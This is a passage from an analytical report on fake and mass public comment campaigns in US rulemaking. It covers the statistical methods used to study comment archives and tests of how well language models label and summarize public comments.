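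Even this range is too narrow, because it treats the five people who replied as a random sample of all the senders. Only 3% of those contacted replied. People angry about a forged letter may have been more likely to answer, which would raise the share of denials. People who had never heard of the rules may have deleted the district's message as spam, which would lower it. Some of the three who denied sending letters may have clicked a button months earlier and forgotten. And if staff chose the 172 because their emails looked suspicious, the replies are weak evidence about the other senders. Going only by what the district learned, between 3 and 170 of the 172 did not send their letters.

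An estimate accurate to within ten percentage points would take about 100 replies. At the same response rate, staff would have to contact about 3,300 people, and they would still not know how those who didn't reply differed from those who did. The district told Takemura that it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

Others were less careful about the number three. The Sierra Club wrote "several" people in its press release, *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, and associations of California cities and counties wrote "many" in a letter. The number contacted also varies slightly, with Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* giving "roughly 175". The Sierra Club, which had campaigned for the heater rules, also described all 20,000 comments as AI-generated. The records show only that the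 comments went through CiviClick's platform, and the district has not established that AI wrote any of them. Clevinger denies that the company used AI in this campaign, although he confirms that it offers clients AI tools to personalize messages. The company also denies sending emails without consent. The headline on Government Technology's reprint treats the use of AI and the effect on the vote as settled, but the article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI.

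The case is solid evidence of a mass comment campaign and decent evidence that at least three comments were falsely attributed. So far, there is only suspicion that any comments were computer-generated.

Similar accusations have come up elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a business-backed group used another platform, Speak4, to email air regulators, and the San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who had not agreed to the messages sent in their names. Chevron gave $150,000 to a Bay Area group accused of using AI to oppose heat pump rules, and the group claimed victory when regulators recommended a delay (Green, *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*,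 2026). In Ohio, officials faced seemingly fake comments on clean energy, and by August 2026 some people there wanted a crackdown (SEJ, *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy*, 2026).

### California's response

In March 2026, 22 California officials asked the state's Attorney General and four district attorneys to investigate the two air quality campaigns. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote about the case that spring.

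State senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced a bill, SB 1159, the day after the Los Angeles Times story. It passed its final votes 74–0 and 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it on September 30. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), an AI system is not a "person" or "member of the public" under state laws on open meetings, public records and rulemaking. People may still use AI to take part themselves, as long as they do so about as often as an ordinary person would. The law also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency.

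That last provision seems to be a response to the heater emails, but it may not cover them. If Clevinger's denial is true, the campaign involved no AI, and anyone who forged a name would be liable under older laws on fraud or impersonation. The lead generators of 2017 needed only a list of names and ordinary software. A ban on false attribution by any means would have fit the evidence better.

Enforcement is another weak point. The law lets agencies use the detection tools that AI developers must provide under a separate California act. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), those tools check images, audio and video, so they would be of little use on an email. The committee's staff also noted that no agency now treats AI systems as people, so they were unsure what the bill would change. Two civil-liberties groups, Oakland Privacy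 and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill, fearing that officials would have to question commenters to find out who was human, or would dismiss a real person as a machine. Their fear is reasonable, since readers may not be able to recognize machine-written comments.

### A comment counter that anyone could inflate

Most US agencies collect comments through Regulations.gov, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the docket's public total. One submission could therefore raise the count by nearly a million. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) explains how the loophole worked and how it ended.

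*No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, published in Haddad's newsletter (presentofcoding, 2026), describes a July test of the comment count on a Bureau of Land Management notice about wilderness. The count stood at 310 one morning. A single comment was then submitted on behalf of 999,999 entities, and by the next day the count had passed a million.

The flaw mattered because journalists quote these totals. News outlets had reported 500,000 comments on a proposal by the White House budget office (OMB) to change the rules for federal grants. Marcum and Haddad first thought the true number was close to the 50,000 or so already posted. OMB eventually posted 164,654, which was more than they had thought but only about a third of the reported figure.

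On September 4 GSA removed the question from the form, and six days later it relabelled the count, but it did not correct the old totals. A maintenance order for one model of Airbus aircraft still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad cannot prove that someone inflated that figure, but they can think of no other explanation. In their random sample of 300 proposed rules, most totals closely matched the number of comments posted. A large gap can also result from an agency's normal posting practice. The Environmental Protection Agency received 121,798 comments on a water rule and posted 2,095, largely because it posts one representative letter for each mass campaign.

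Removing the question may give officials more comments to sort. A reader of the July post, who had audited bulk submissions from 2005 to 2020, argued that if established organizations can no longer file one attachment for all their members, they will tell each member to comment separately. He also said these organizations had not inflated their numbers, because they did not want an agency to catch them lying. GSA had already closed another bulk route in 2025, when it disabled the tool that let organizations pass on comments from their own websites, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025). ACUS had said the tool helped agencies by showing them which organization a large batch came from.

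A model that reads comments would not detect an inflated counter, because the extra counts have no text attached. But a summary that opens with the official total would repeat the false number, however well it summarized the arguments.

### Undetected fraud and the effect on decisions

Most of these cases came to light because the senders were careless or the numbers were far out of proportion. Senators came across their own names, and commissioners wrote back to constituents. A campaign that sent 300 emails instead of 20,000, worded each one differently and invented the names would have shown few of these signs. It would also suit a smaller consultation, where 300 responses could change a tally or create a theme.

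Some evidence suggests that fraud of this sort goes unnoticed. Three of the firms in the net neutrality case had worked on more than 100 other campaigns, which produced about a million more fake comments and 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. Investigators presumably found these because they already had the firms' records. Even so, they never learned who sent the 1.6 million comments in the table's last row. The known cases therefore don't show what share of comments in an ordinary docket is fake. Staff could estimate that share by contacting a random sample of commenters on routine proposals, though the heater case suggests that email would work poorly.

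It is even harder to establish whether a flood changed the decision. Pai had announced his plan to repeal net neutrality before most of the comments arrived, and it is hard to believe that fake comments on either side swayed him. In the heater case, people inside the air district told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said they made a "massive difference", but he said so in a sponsored article and had an interest in looking effective.

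The board faced plenty of other pressure. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. The federal prosecutor for the region had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reported that right after the vote, members agreed 7–4 to consider softer options, citing costs and the strain on the electric grid. Two of the seven opponents would have had to switch sides for the proposal to pass.

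In the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling*, supervisors who sit on the board objected to a $7 billion cost and to overregulation. They wrote that more than 250 people had spoken out against the plan, but the Los Angeles Times reported that about 250 people joined the meeting to comment, including supporters. Cost is a good reason to vote no, but a politician swayed by 20,000 emails complaining about cost would give the same reason, so the supervisors' explanation doesn't show whether the emails influenced them.

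## What statistical studies of comment archives show

A single vote in Los Angeles can't show whether comments influence officials, so researchers have looked for patterns across many rules, using the comments that US agencies publish. Most of these rules deal with pollution, health or other subjects that have little to do with AI.

### Counting words before language models

The simplest method is to search for telling phrases. The Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2017) describes a random sample of 220,000 net neutrality comments, in which 25 phrases identified 90% as form letters. The institute's staff sorted the sample by hand into comments for and against repeal, and noted the phrases typical of each side so that software could sort the rest. To measure strength of feeling, they averaged the scores of each comment's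 words on a ready-made list of positive and negative terms, a method that rates "breathtakingly stupid" as positive.

One analysis of public comments on repealing net neutrality rules found that 61% opposed repeal. Among the comments left after removing those with addresses from a fake-email generator, 68% favored it. But the broadband industry's fake comments used real people's names, so this filter probably missed most of them, and the second figure was not a better guide to public opinion than the first.

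A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same comments, without a preset list of phrases, and describes each comment as a mixture of those groups. In a large consultation on hiring audits, one group might contain "audit", "cost" and "small", and an analyst would have to read the words and name the topic. Standard topic models ignore word order, so they treat "audits cost too much" and "audits do not cost too much" almost alike. They also rely on repetition, so a warning that one statistician sends once will not form a topic.

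Eidelman and Grom (2019), in *Argument Identification in Public Comments from eRulemaking*, came closer to what agencies want. Three regulatory specialists read about 20,000 comments and listed the kinds of claim people make for or against a rule, and software was then trained to recognize those kinds. The software distinguishes objections about cost from objections about clarity, but it doesn't identify the specific objection.

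### Finding copies of a form letter

The usual measure for grouping near-identical comments is Jaccard similarity, the number of items two texts share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The items are often overlapping runs of words, called shingles. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026), a study of comments to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), used three-word shingles and a threshold of 0.7.

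Response 1 in the invented consultation reads "Hiring software discriminates. Make audits compulsory." Its six words give four shingles:

- hiring software discriminates
- software discriminates make
- discriminates make audits
- make audits compulsory

Response 3 repeats those six words and adds twelve about being 58 and having had no interview in a year. It has 16 shingles, including the same four, so

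J = shared shingles / all different shingles = 4 / 16 = 0.25.

At a threshold of 0.7, the software would treat response 3 as an independent comment. This would preserve the personal sentence but make the campaign look smaller than it was. Real form letters are longer, and those sent to the EPA average 223 words, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019). If someone adds the same twelve words to the end of such a letter, the two versions share 221 of 233 shingles, a similarity of 0.95. The software then files the letter as a copy, and probably no one reads the new sentence.

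Rewording a letter lowers its measured similarity to the original. Each changed word in the middle of a letter breaks three shingles (overlapping three-word sequences), so 14 scattered changes in 223 words lower the similarity to 0.68. Campaigns were already rewording letters before language models. The Technology Policy Institute found a net neutrality letter with a menu of synonyms that gave 1,440 versions of one sentence.

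Comparing every pair among ten million comments would take about 50 trillion comparisons. MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity faster. The software applies a hash function, a fixed formula that scrambles text into a number, to every shingle and keeps the smallest number from each comment. Responses 1 and 3 have 16 different shingles between them, each equally likely to produce the smallest number. The two comments have the same minimum only if the shingle that produces it is one of the four they share, so the chance of a match is 4 in 16, which is their Jaccard similarity. With 200 hash functions, each comment gets a signature of 200 numbers, and the share of positions where two signatures match estimates the similarity, here with a standard error of about 0.03. The software can then skip pairs whose signatures have no block of numbers in common.

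Other methods of finding copies give different results. *When Models Disagree* compares only the first 500 characters of each comment, and on one docket it traced 475 of 1,260 comments to nine templates. This method treats a long form letter as unique if the sender adds a personal sentence at the top, but ignores a sentence added at the end. The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord deletes phrases copied from the proposed rule and then groups comments that share a ten-word phrase with at least 99 others, as *Chapter 3 Policy Influence* explains, so a letter stays in its campaign however much personal text the sender adds.

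### A few dockets draw most of the comments

Marcum and Paine counted 19.77 million published comments on 62,432 rulemaking dockets at Regulations.gov. The average number of comments per year rose from about 46,000 in 2000–2007 to 279,000 in 2008–2015 and 1.52 million in 2016–2025. The early figures are unreliable because agencies moved to the site gradually and dated old files inconsistently. The growth did not come from agencies opening more dockets.

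The distribution of comments per docket is heavy-tailed, with a small number of dockets accounting for much of the total. The mean, about 317 comments per docket, is therefore of very little use for predicting how many an agency will receive. Marcum and Paine found that the distribution roughly follows a power law, although a strict power law does not fit recent years and a lognormal curve fits the tail about as well. The choice of curve hardly matters for staffing, because under either one an agency can go years without a surge and then receive more comments on one rule than on all its others combined.

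Most near-duplicate comments belong to a small number of large groups. Spangher and colleagues used MinHash to look for near-duplicates among 10.8 million comments. They found none for 73% of the comments, and another 20% belonged to 424 groups of at least a thousand letters each. The largest group, from a 2017 review of national monuments, had about 98,000 letters.

These figures probably understate the role of campaigns, because agencies often post one copy of a letter they received thousands of times, and MinHash separates reworded copies of the same letter. Judge-Lord's data cover 58.4 million comments received on rules from 2005 to 2020. According to *Chapter 2 Public Pressure*, 100 organizations mobilized over 80% of public comments.

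The archive of comments on AI policy is much smaller. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets on AI, including requests for information as well as proposed rules. They used a language model to extract the sources that commenters cited. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses supplied less evidence than those from other groups, while those from universities, governments and civil society organizations cited more research and law. This is evidence against the fear that companies overwhelm AI regulators with technical material, at least through public comments.

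However, Tran and colleagues analysed only 2,664 of those comments. They excluded copies, unreadable files and attachments under two pages. The length rule alone removed 10,452 comments, 80% of them from individuals, and would also have excluded the statistician's two sentences. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of citations, but they leave out most of the people who wrote.

### Linking comments to rules in DOCKET

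Spangher and colleagues built DOCKET partly to test whether language models can write comments like the public's. It is also the largest attempt so far to trace what agencies did with human comments, which it records from 2016 to 2026. It includes 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final ones, while most earlier studies covered tens or hundreds of rules.

One language model splits the rules into provisions, each a single command, permission, condition or exception. Another takes a representative comment from each group of near-duplicates and splits it into claims. It also splits the agency's published discussion of comments into separate responses. This produces 676,000 provisions, 13.6 million claims and about 94,000 responses.

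The pipeline then matches claims with agency responses. It first converts every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. For each agency response, it retrieves the 500 claims with the nearest embeddings. A small model, trained on examples, processes the two texts in each pair together and scores how likely they are to match. Pairs that score above 0.20 go to a larger language model for a final decision. Similar steps link claims to provisions in the proposed and final rules.

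The small model is the weakest part of the system. Its F1 score, which combines the share of true matches it finds with the share of its matches that are correct, is 0.69 overall but below 0.1 at six agencies with few test examples. The low threshold of 0.20 partly compensates by passing doubtful pairs to the larger model.

The best check uses the FCC's 2017 net neutrality order, which, unusually, cited individual comments by number. Cassandra Handan-Nader had earlier recovered about 1,200 of these links, and the pipeline found 88% of them. It also found roughly nine times as many responses as the order cited. Many of these could be genuine, since agencies often answer groups of commenters without naming anyone, but a test against known links can't show how many are false.

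Spangher and colleagues also found that the final decision depended heavily on the prompt. At first the larger model agreed with only 67% of a set of known links, because it treated a response that disagreed with a comment as not addressing it. Agreement rose to 96% once the prompt explained that an agency can address a comment by rejecting it. An agency that used a model to check whether it had answered everyone could easily make the same mistake.

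Language models did nearly all the labelling in DOCKET, and one person checked a small sample. That person, who could see the model's labels, accepted 97 of the 102 that could be judged, and eight out of ten for links between responses and comments. The paper's main text describes fifty labels per step, but its appendix accounts for ten at most. DOCKET's results are therefore estimates, and their error rates are not known very precisely.

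The matching also excludes the FCC's comments, except in that one test, so the findings on how agencies respond leave out nearly three-quarters of the 42.3 million comments.

Among the rest, the share of comments that get a response depends a great deal on what one counts.

| What is counted | Share linked to an agency response |
|---|---|
| Groups of near-identical comments, by agency | 27–87% |
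| All comments | About 18% |
| Groups that address a specific provision, in 558 selected dockets | 54% |
| Medium and long comments that are not form letters, in the same dockets | 17% |
| All comments in the same dockets | 6.5% |

The range by agency comes from samples of pairs that the software had already picked out as possible matches, so its figures are probably too high and do not show that most commenters get an answer. A low rate is not evidence that an agency broke the law either, because the law lets agencies ignore comments that raise nothing significant.

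Spangher and colleagues used a model to check whether commenters' wording enters rules. The model examined 1,000 cases in which a comment matched a provision that the agency had changed or added. In changed provisions, it found wording taken directly from the comment 11% of the time and the same concern in the agency's own words another 12% of the time. For added provisions, the figures were 26% and 32%. These percentages cover only comments already matched to a revised part of a rule, so they don't measure how likely an ordinary comment is to change a rule.

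A person who checked the cases without seeing the labels confirmed 80% of those the model had marked as direct borrowing, but also saw borrowed language in most of the cases the model had put in other categories. The model may have missed a lot of borrowing, or borrowing may be hard to tell apart from two people writing about the same subject.

### Whether mass campaigns get results

*Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022), the largest study of campaigns alone, examined 1,049 of them across 22 EPA rulemakings. The agency referred to campaigns, but less often than to other comments, and its final rules generally did not match what campaigns had asked for. According to an earlier summary of the project by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the EPA acknowledged about 80% of both campaigns and comments from organizations, but referred to each organization's comment 14 times on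 average and to each campaign three times. The changes in the rules matched 42% of organizations' requests and 26% of campaigns' requests.

Judge-Lord argues that comparing form letters with technical comments doesn't show that the letters are a waste of effort, because the two work together. The Sierra Club's lawyers, for example, write a long technical comment while its digital staff organize form letters in support of the same rule. The letters are meant to add weight to the lawyers' comment, so the relevant test is whether that comment does better with a campaign than without one. Counting organizations separately also makes one coalition's campaign look like dozens of independent ones.

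Judge-Lord grouped organizations into coalitions and had assistants compare by hand the draft and final versions of 31 rules with mass campaigns and 45 without. They scored each coalition from −2 (the rule moved in the opposite direction from what the coalition wanted) to 2 (the coalition got most of what it wanted). On a 2015 water rule, environmental groups sent a 69-page technical comment and about 944,000 form letters, and scored 1. On a 2009 air-quality rule, a smaller environmental coalition with no mass campaign also scored 1.

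The full sample gave little evidence that campaigns help. The estimated effect changed sign depending on how comments were counted, and among those that ran campaigns, public interest groups tended to do worse than private interests. Support for the proposed rule was by far the strongest predictor of success, and coalitions that supported it did about 1.5 points better.

Judge-Lord's unit of analysis seems better than Balla's, but it can't establish whether campaigns change rules. If groups run campaigns mainly on rules they expect to lose, campaigns will look useless even when they reduce the damage. An agency may also soften a draft because it expects a campaign, and comparing the draft with the final rule would miss that. The two studies do provide fairly strong evidence against the idea that an agency gives way in proportion to the number of letters.

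### Why matching text does not prove influence

One of DOCKET's strongest examples of borrowed wording concerns restricted airspace. A commenter wrote that the area would be active less than 36 days a year, and the final rule limited it to 36 days. But the commenter was arguing for a temporary flight restriction instead, and presumably took the number from existing plans for the airspace, which the agency could also have used.

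Even when a comment asks for exactly the change that follows, the agency may have already been planning it, or other people may have asked for it in meetings. Fan and Yao mention White House review, lawsuits, legal deadlines and the agency's own technical work as other reasons why rules change. They traced 12,243 proposed obligations through 29 EPA rulemakings and found that comments addressed only 684 of them. The agency revised about half of all the obligations, so roughly nine in ten revisions must have been to text that, as far as the software could tell, nobody had commented on. The software may have missed comments that made a point in unfamiliar words, but it would need to have missed a great many to reverse this result.

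Obligations that five or more people commented on changed more often than the rest (69% against 52%), but much of that gap may arise because controversial rules change more in general. When compared with other obligations in the same rule, their odds of revision were 1.54 times as high, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 2.87, which is compatible with a substantial effect or none. Whether commenters supported or opposed the obligation also made no clear difference.

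Software is not very good at recognizing a real change, either. If a deadline goes from 60 days to 30, the sentence stays almost identical while the duty changes a lot. Fan and Yao's program compared the old and new texts for similarity and classed 58 of 116 heavily discussed obligations as merely edited. Two people who asked whether a company would have to behave differently found only 15 such cases. Estimates of how many proposed obligations disappear vary even more widely. Fan and Yao's figures imply under 2%, DOCKET's imply 43%, and Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* gives about two-thirds. The studies covered different sets of rules, but a gap that large must be partly due to the matching methods.

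An agency's citation of a comment does not prove that the comment influenced the rule. Fan and Yao cite work by Love on 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of references to comments came with no responsive change in the binding text. An agency has good legal reasons to discuss an objection it does not intend to accept.

### What a summary would have to keep

The case for specific, expert comments is still fairly good, because several imperfect kinds of evidence support it. In Balla's study, the rules matched requests from organizations more often than requests from campaigns. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of economically important rules, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised, and did so more readily when asked to clarify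 language than to change policy. Commenters probably have the most effect when they give officials something to use in a draft.

A list of themes and totals often loses the specific change a commenter requested. The Department of Transportation proposed that airlines tell passengers when their wheelchairs had been loaded and unloaded. One commenter suggested requiring notice when a wheelchair was not loaded. The final rule requires airlines to tell passengers before the cabin door closes whether the wheelchair is on board, and whether it was too large to fit. If a summary had reduced the comment to "concerns about notification", the people drafting the final rule could not have learned of the suggestion from it. A useful summary would have to keep the provision at issue, the change requested and the reason, along with any figures, conditions and sources, and a link to the original.

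Officials also can't find these comments just by looking at who sent them. Spangher and colleagues' model classed nearly one in ten comments from individuals as technical. Individuals sent about 7.7 million of the 8.3 million comments in this part of the data, so that would be some 700,000 technical comments, several times the 164,000 comments of any kind from industry. (It also means that the paper's overall figure of 30% can't describe all comments equally. With so many individuals, the overall share could not exceed about 17%, so the higher figure presumably gives organizations more weight.)

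It would also be unsafe to keep only comments that look expert. Response 10 cites no study, names no provision and proposes no wording, so a pipeline that ranked comments by citations and technical vocabulary would put the statistician's comment near the bottom. Judge-Lord's sample left out unique comments typed into a web form, and Tran and colleagues left out short attachments, so neither study can show how often a plain two-sentence argument changes an official's mind.

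## Tests of whether machine summaries keep what people said

Old rulemakings can't show whether a machine summary would have kept an argument like the statistician's, because people read most of those comments. Researchers can test this directly by giving models a known set of comments and comparing the output with the input. Some tests cover labelling, in which a model assigns each response a stance or a theme. Others cover written summaries, in which a model turns many responses into a page of prose. A model can be good at one task and bad at the other. None of the main tests used comments on AI policy, so their results may not hold for those comments.

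### Four models label 1,260 comments

*When Models Disagree* has the most useful test of labelling because it used a real docket. The US Department of Agriculture had proposed rules on which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. The researchers asked four models to say whether each of the 1,260 comments supported or opposed the rules and to name its main argument in one or two words. They worded the instructions in five ways, from a bare request to a detailed one with examples, and ran each version once per model.

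| Model | Stance accuracy | Number of themes | Entropy (bits) | Gini | Theme accuracy with an expert list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% | 232 | 6.00 | 0.71 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 237 | 5.99 | 0.72 | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 162 | 5.30 | 0.75 | 55% |
| Mistral Medium | 96% | 137 | 5.16 | 0.77 | 41% |

Every column except the last shows averages over the five wordings. The stance figures come from 150 comments that the researchers labelled themselves, so the gap between the best and worst models is about four comments. The models had no option to mark a stance as unclear.

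The themes varied much more. The wording of the request had some effect on the number of themes, but not in the same direction for every model. GPT-5.4 produced 288 themes from the bare request and 196 from the detailed one, while Gemini produced more from the detailed one. An agency that chose its model by stance accuracy would have picked Mistral Medium, which later did worst at matching comments to the experts' themes.

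### What entropy, Gini and overlap measure

Entropy measures how evenly comments are spread over themes. If pᵢ is the share of comments under theme i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

If each of the ten responses about hiring audits is given one theme, the broad list has seven under fairness and three under practicality, for an entropy (H) of 0.88 bits. The narrow list, with response 6 counted only under cost, has groups of four, two, two, one and one, for an entropy of 2.12 bits. Two to the power of H is the number of equally common themes that would have the same entropy, which is about 1.8 for the broad list and 4.4 for the narrow one. By this conversion, Gemini's themes for the food-benefit comments had the same entropy as 64 equally common themes, and Mistral's had the same entropy as 36.

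The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the themes are in size. It is 0 if every theme has the same number of comments and comes close to 1 if one theme out of many has nearly all of them. With xᵢ comments under theme i and n themes,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ).

The broad list has a Gini coefficient of 0.20 and the narrow one 0.28, so the narrow list looks more unequal even though it keeps the statistician's warning. The coefficient is therefore a poor measure of whether arguments were lost. In the study, it hardly changed when the expert list cut the number of themes from a couple of hundred to about 16.

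Neither measure tests whether a label fits its comment. A program that assigned themes at random would score very well on entropy, and several of the 237 themes may be different names for the same argument.

The researchers used Jaccard similarity to measure overlap between the lists of theme labels. It averaged 0.13 when the same model worked from two different wordings and 0.03 between different models. For lists of 137 and 237 themes, 0.03 means about 11 labels in common. But the measure only matches identical labels, so "reduced access" and "reduced food access" count as different themes. The broad and narrow lists for the ten responses would score zero.

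The researchers also compared labels comment by comment. All four models agreed on the theme of 1.4% of comments, and they gave 78% of comments three or four different themes. These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. In the paper's example of a deep split, the labels include "reduced access", "access exception", "access concerns" and "food access", and most officials would take at least three of those to mean the same thing.

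The results with a fixed list are more informative because they remove differences in vocabulary. Nutrition researchers had earlier read 303 of the comments and listed the arguments in them. When the models had to choose from 17 categories based on that list, all four agreed on 30% of comments. They split between two themes on 49% and among three or four on 12%, and they disagreed about stance on the remaining 9%. On the 150 hand-labelled comments, they chose the right category between 41% and 70% of the time.

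Some of those errors are near misses, since the list has separate categories for nutrition, health, and the relationship between the two. The models also had to pick one category per comment. One convenience-store worker wrote that fresh food would spoil, that benefit recipients were not the only customers, and that the government shouldn't set a minimum number of units on display. A single label leaves out most of that comment, whichever model assigns it. A tool like Consult, which can attach several themes to a response, should lose less. The percentages also include the 475 form-letter copies, so a letter that the models labeled differently counts once for every person who sent it.

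These are serious limits, and one docket on a fairly technical subject isn't enough to establish how models behave on others. But the study does show that a good stance score is very weak evidence of how well a model handles themes.

### An audit based on disagreement

*When Models Disagree* proposes that an agency keep every model's label and sort the comments by how far the labels diverge, to guide which ones people read. The more common approach is to combine the models' labels into one, for example by majority vote, but a vote would discard a minority label, which may come from the only model that detected an unusual argument.

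How much reading this saves depends on which comments the agency sends to staff. Even with the expert list, the models differed on 883 of the 1,260 comments, so sending all of those would save little. Sending only the 266 that had three or more themes or a dispute about stance would give staff a more manageable number to read.

The researchers tried part of the method on 40 comments. The four models and one person each gave every comment a label and a supporting quote, and then could revise. The models saw one another's first labels, while the person saw the labels from both rounds. GPT-5.4 and Gemini changed nine labels each and never introduced a new idea. Mistral and Llama changed 17 each. The person changed 21, and nine of those new labels expressed ideas absent from the first round.

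A human reader clearly adds something, though the counts don't show that the new labels were better. One commenter supported the rule because millions of families could not improve their health "due to financial limitations and lack of access to healthy foods". The annotator first labelled this as improving the health of less affluent people, then saw a quote a model had picked out and broadened the label to population health. The first label seems closer to what the commenter wrote. Reviewers should probably record their own reading before they see a machine's, as this annotator did, and officials should keep both.

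The number of new ideas also depends on how the researchers grouped similar labels. Software did the first grouping, and the researchers then merged some groups by hand. This reduced the number of Llama's 40 second-round labels that counted as new from 20 to 12. The study also had only one annotator, so there is no way to tell whether people in general would add the same ideas.

The audit's more basic weakness is that models can all agree and still be wrong. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) used three models to code students' written answers and accepted the 59% that all three coded identically, but warned that agreement does not show that the codes are valid. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of online posts about AI companions, found unanimous codes about 60% of the time. People who checked a sample of its posts agreed with the models on about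 87% of codes. If all four models filed response 10 under fairness to applicants, the audit would never send it to a person. Staff would also need to read a random sample of the comments that the models coded unanimously, and that sample would have to be large to catch something that only one person said.

### The arithmetic of rare themes

Even a fairly accurate classifier can badly miscount how many people raised a rare point. Suppose 10,000 people respond and 200 of them, or 2%, make a particular argument. The classifier correctly tags 90% of those, which is 180. It also wrongly tags 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490. It therefore tags 670 responses, or 6.7% of the total, and 73% of them don't contain the argument.

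Let p be the true share of responses that make the point, s the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of the others that it tags by mistake. The reported share is

r = p × s + (1 − p) × f,

and the share of tagged responses that are correct is p × s / r.

If 40% of people raised a theme, the same classifier would report 39%, and 92% of its tags for that theme would be correct. It would report 5% for a theme that nobody raised. A table of themes can therefore be about right for common themes and mostly wrong for rare ones, and readers can't tell from the table where the numbers become unreliable.

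A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still tag a rare theme poorly. This one is right about 95% of the time on the rare theme, but a program that never tagged anything would be right 98% of the time. For the same reason, the accuracy figures that governments publish for their own tools may not show how well those tools tag rare themes.

If officials know the error rates, they can work backwards. Solving the first equation for p gives

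p = (r − f) / (s − f).

Here that is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, the true share. The rates have to be estimated from a sample of responses that people label by hand. A random sample of 500 would contain only about ten responses that make the point, too few for a good estimate of s. The estimate of f would have a standard error of about one percentage point, which is enough to change the result substantially. If the estimate of f were 4%, the corrected share would be 3.1%, and if it were 6%, the share would be 0.8%.

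It is usually better to check the tagged and untagged responses separately. If people confirm a share a of the tagged responses, and find the point in a share b of the untagged ones, then

p = r × a + (1 − r) × b.

Staff could read all 670 tagged responses and confirm 180 of them, so they would know that at least 1.8% of people made the argument. Another 20 people made it in the 9,330 untagged responses. A sample of 300 untagged responses would most likely include none or one of these. If it included none, the 95% upper limit would be about 1% of the untagged responses, or 93 people, so the true share would lie between 1.8% and 2.7%. Staff would also have read the argument in the respondents' own words, which matters more than the percentage if they have to answer it.

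Form letters complicate both corrections. A wrong tag on a letter with a thousand copies adds a thousand false responses, and reviewers who check a random sample may count each copy in it as separate evidence about the classifier. Officials should measure errors on distinct texts and then add the copies back.

This kind of correction doesn't help with an argument that only one person makes. Even if the classifier had a theme for the statistician's argument, a 5% rate of false tags in a consultation the size of Canada's would mix that response with about 565 others tagged by mistake.

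### How well people agree

Human coders, the obvious standard for judging a labelling model, also disagree with one another. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025) asked people to make up their own labels for sentences. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Judged against a reference set of labels, the models did better than people on easy sentences, which people tended to overcomplicate. People did better on difficult ones, though not consistently.

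*LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) compared GPT-5 with human coders on open-ended survey answers. Their agreement averaged 0.61 on the adjusted Rand index, which measures how similarly two coders group the same answers, from 0 for chance to 1 for identical groupings. The paper compares this with a human figure of 0.68, but that figure compares people's detailed codes with their own broader themes, so it doesn't show how well two people would have agreed.

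Percentage agreement is especially misleading for rare themes. Two coders who each tagged 2% of responses at random would agree 96% of the time, because they would both leave nearly everything untagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If A is the observed agreement and C the agreement that chance would produce, then

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

Suppose two people each tag 20 of 1,000 responses and have ten in common. They agree on 98% of responses, but kappa is only 0.49, and each missed half of what the other found. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports this pattern in real data. In four sets of texts where fewer than 14% of labels were positive, coders agreed more than 85% of the time, yet alpha was below 0.45. Those coders had no training, so an experienced team would presumably do better.

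Models may make different mistakes from people. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tested GPT-4o and two other models on coding German survey answers with a fixed list of categories. Without extra training, the models' distribution of codes could differ greatly from that of human coders, partly because the models handled empty or nonsensical answers badly. After further training on human-coded examples, GPT-4o produced the same distribution as people. These models are now old, but it still makes sense to compare a model's whole distribution with that of a hand-coded sample, because errors that all go one way distort a summary more than errors that cancel out.

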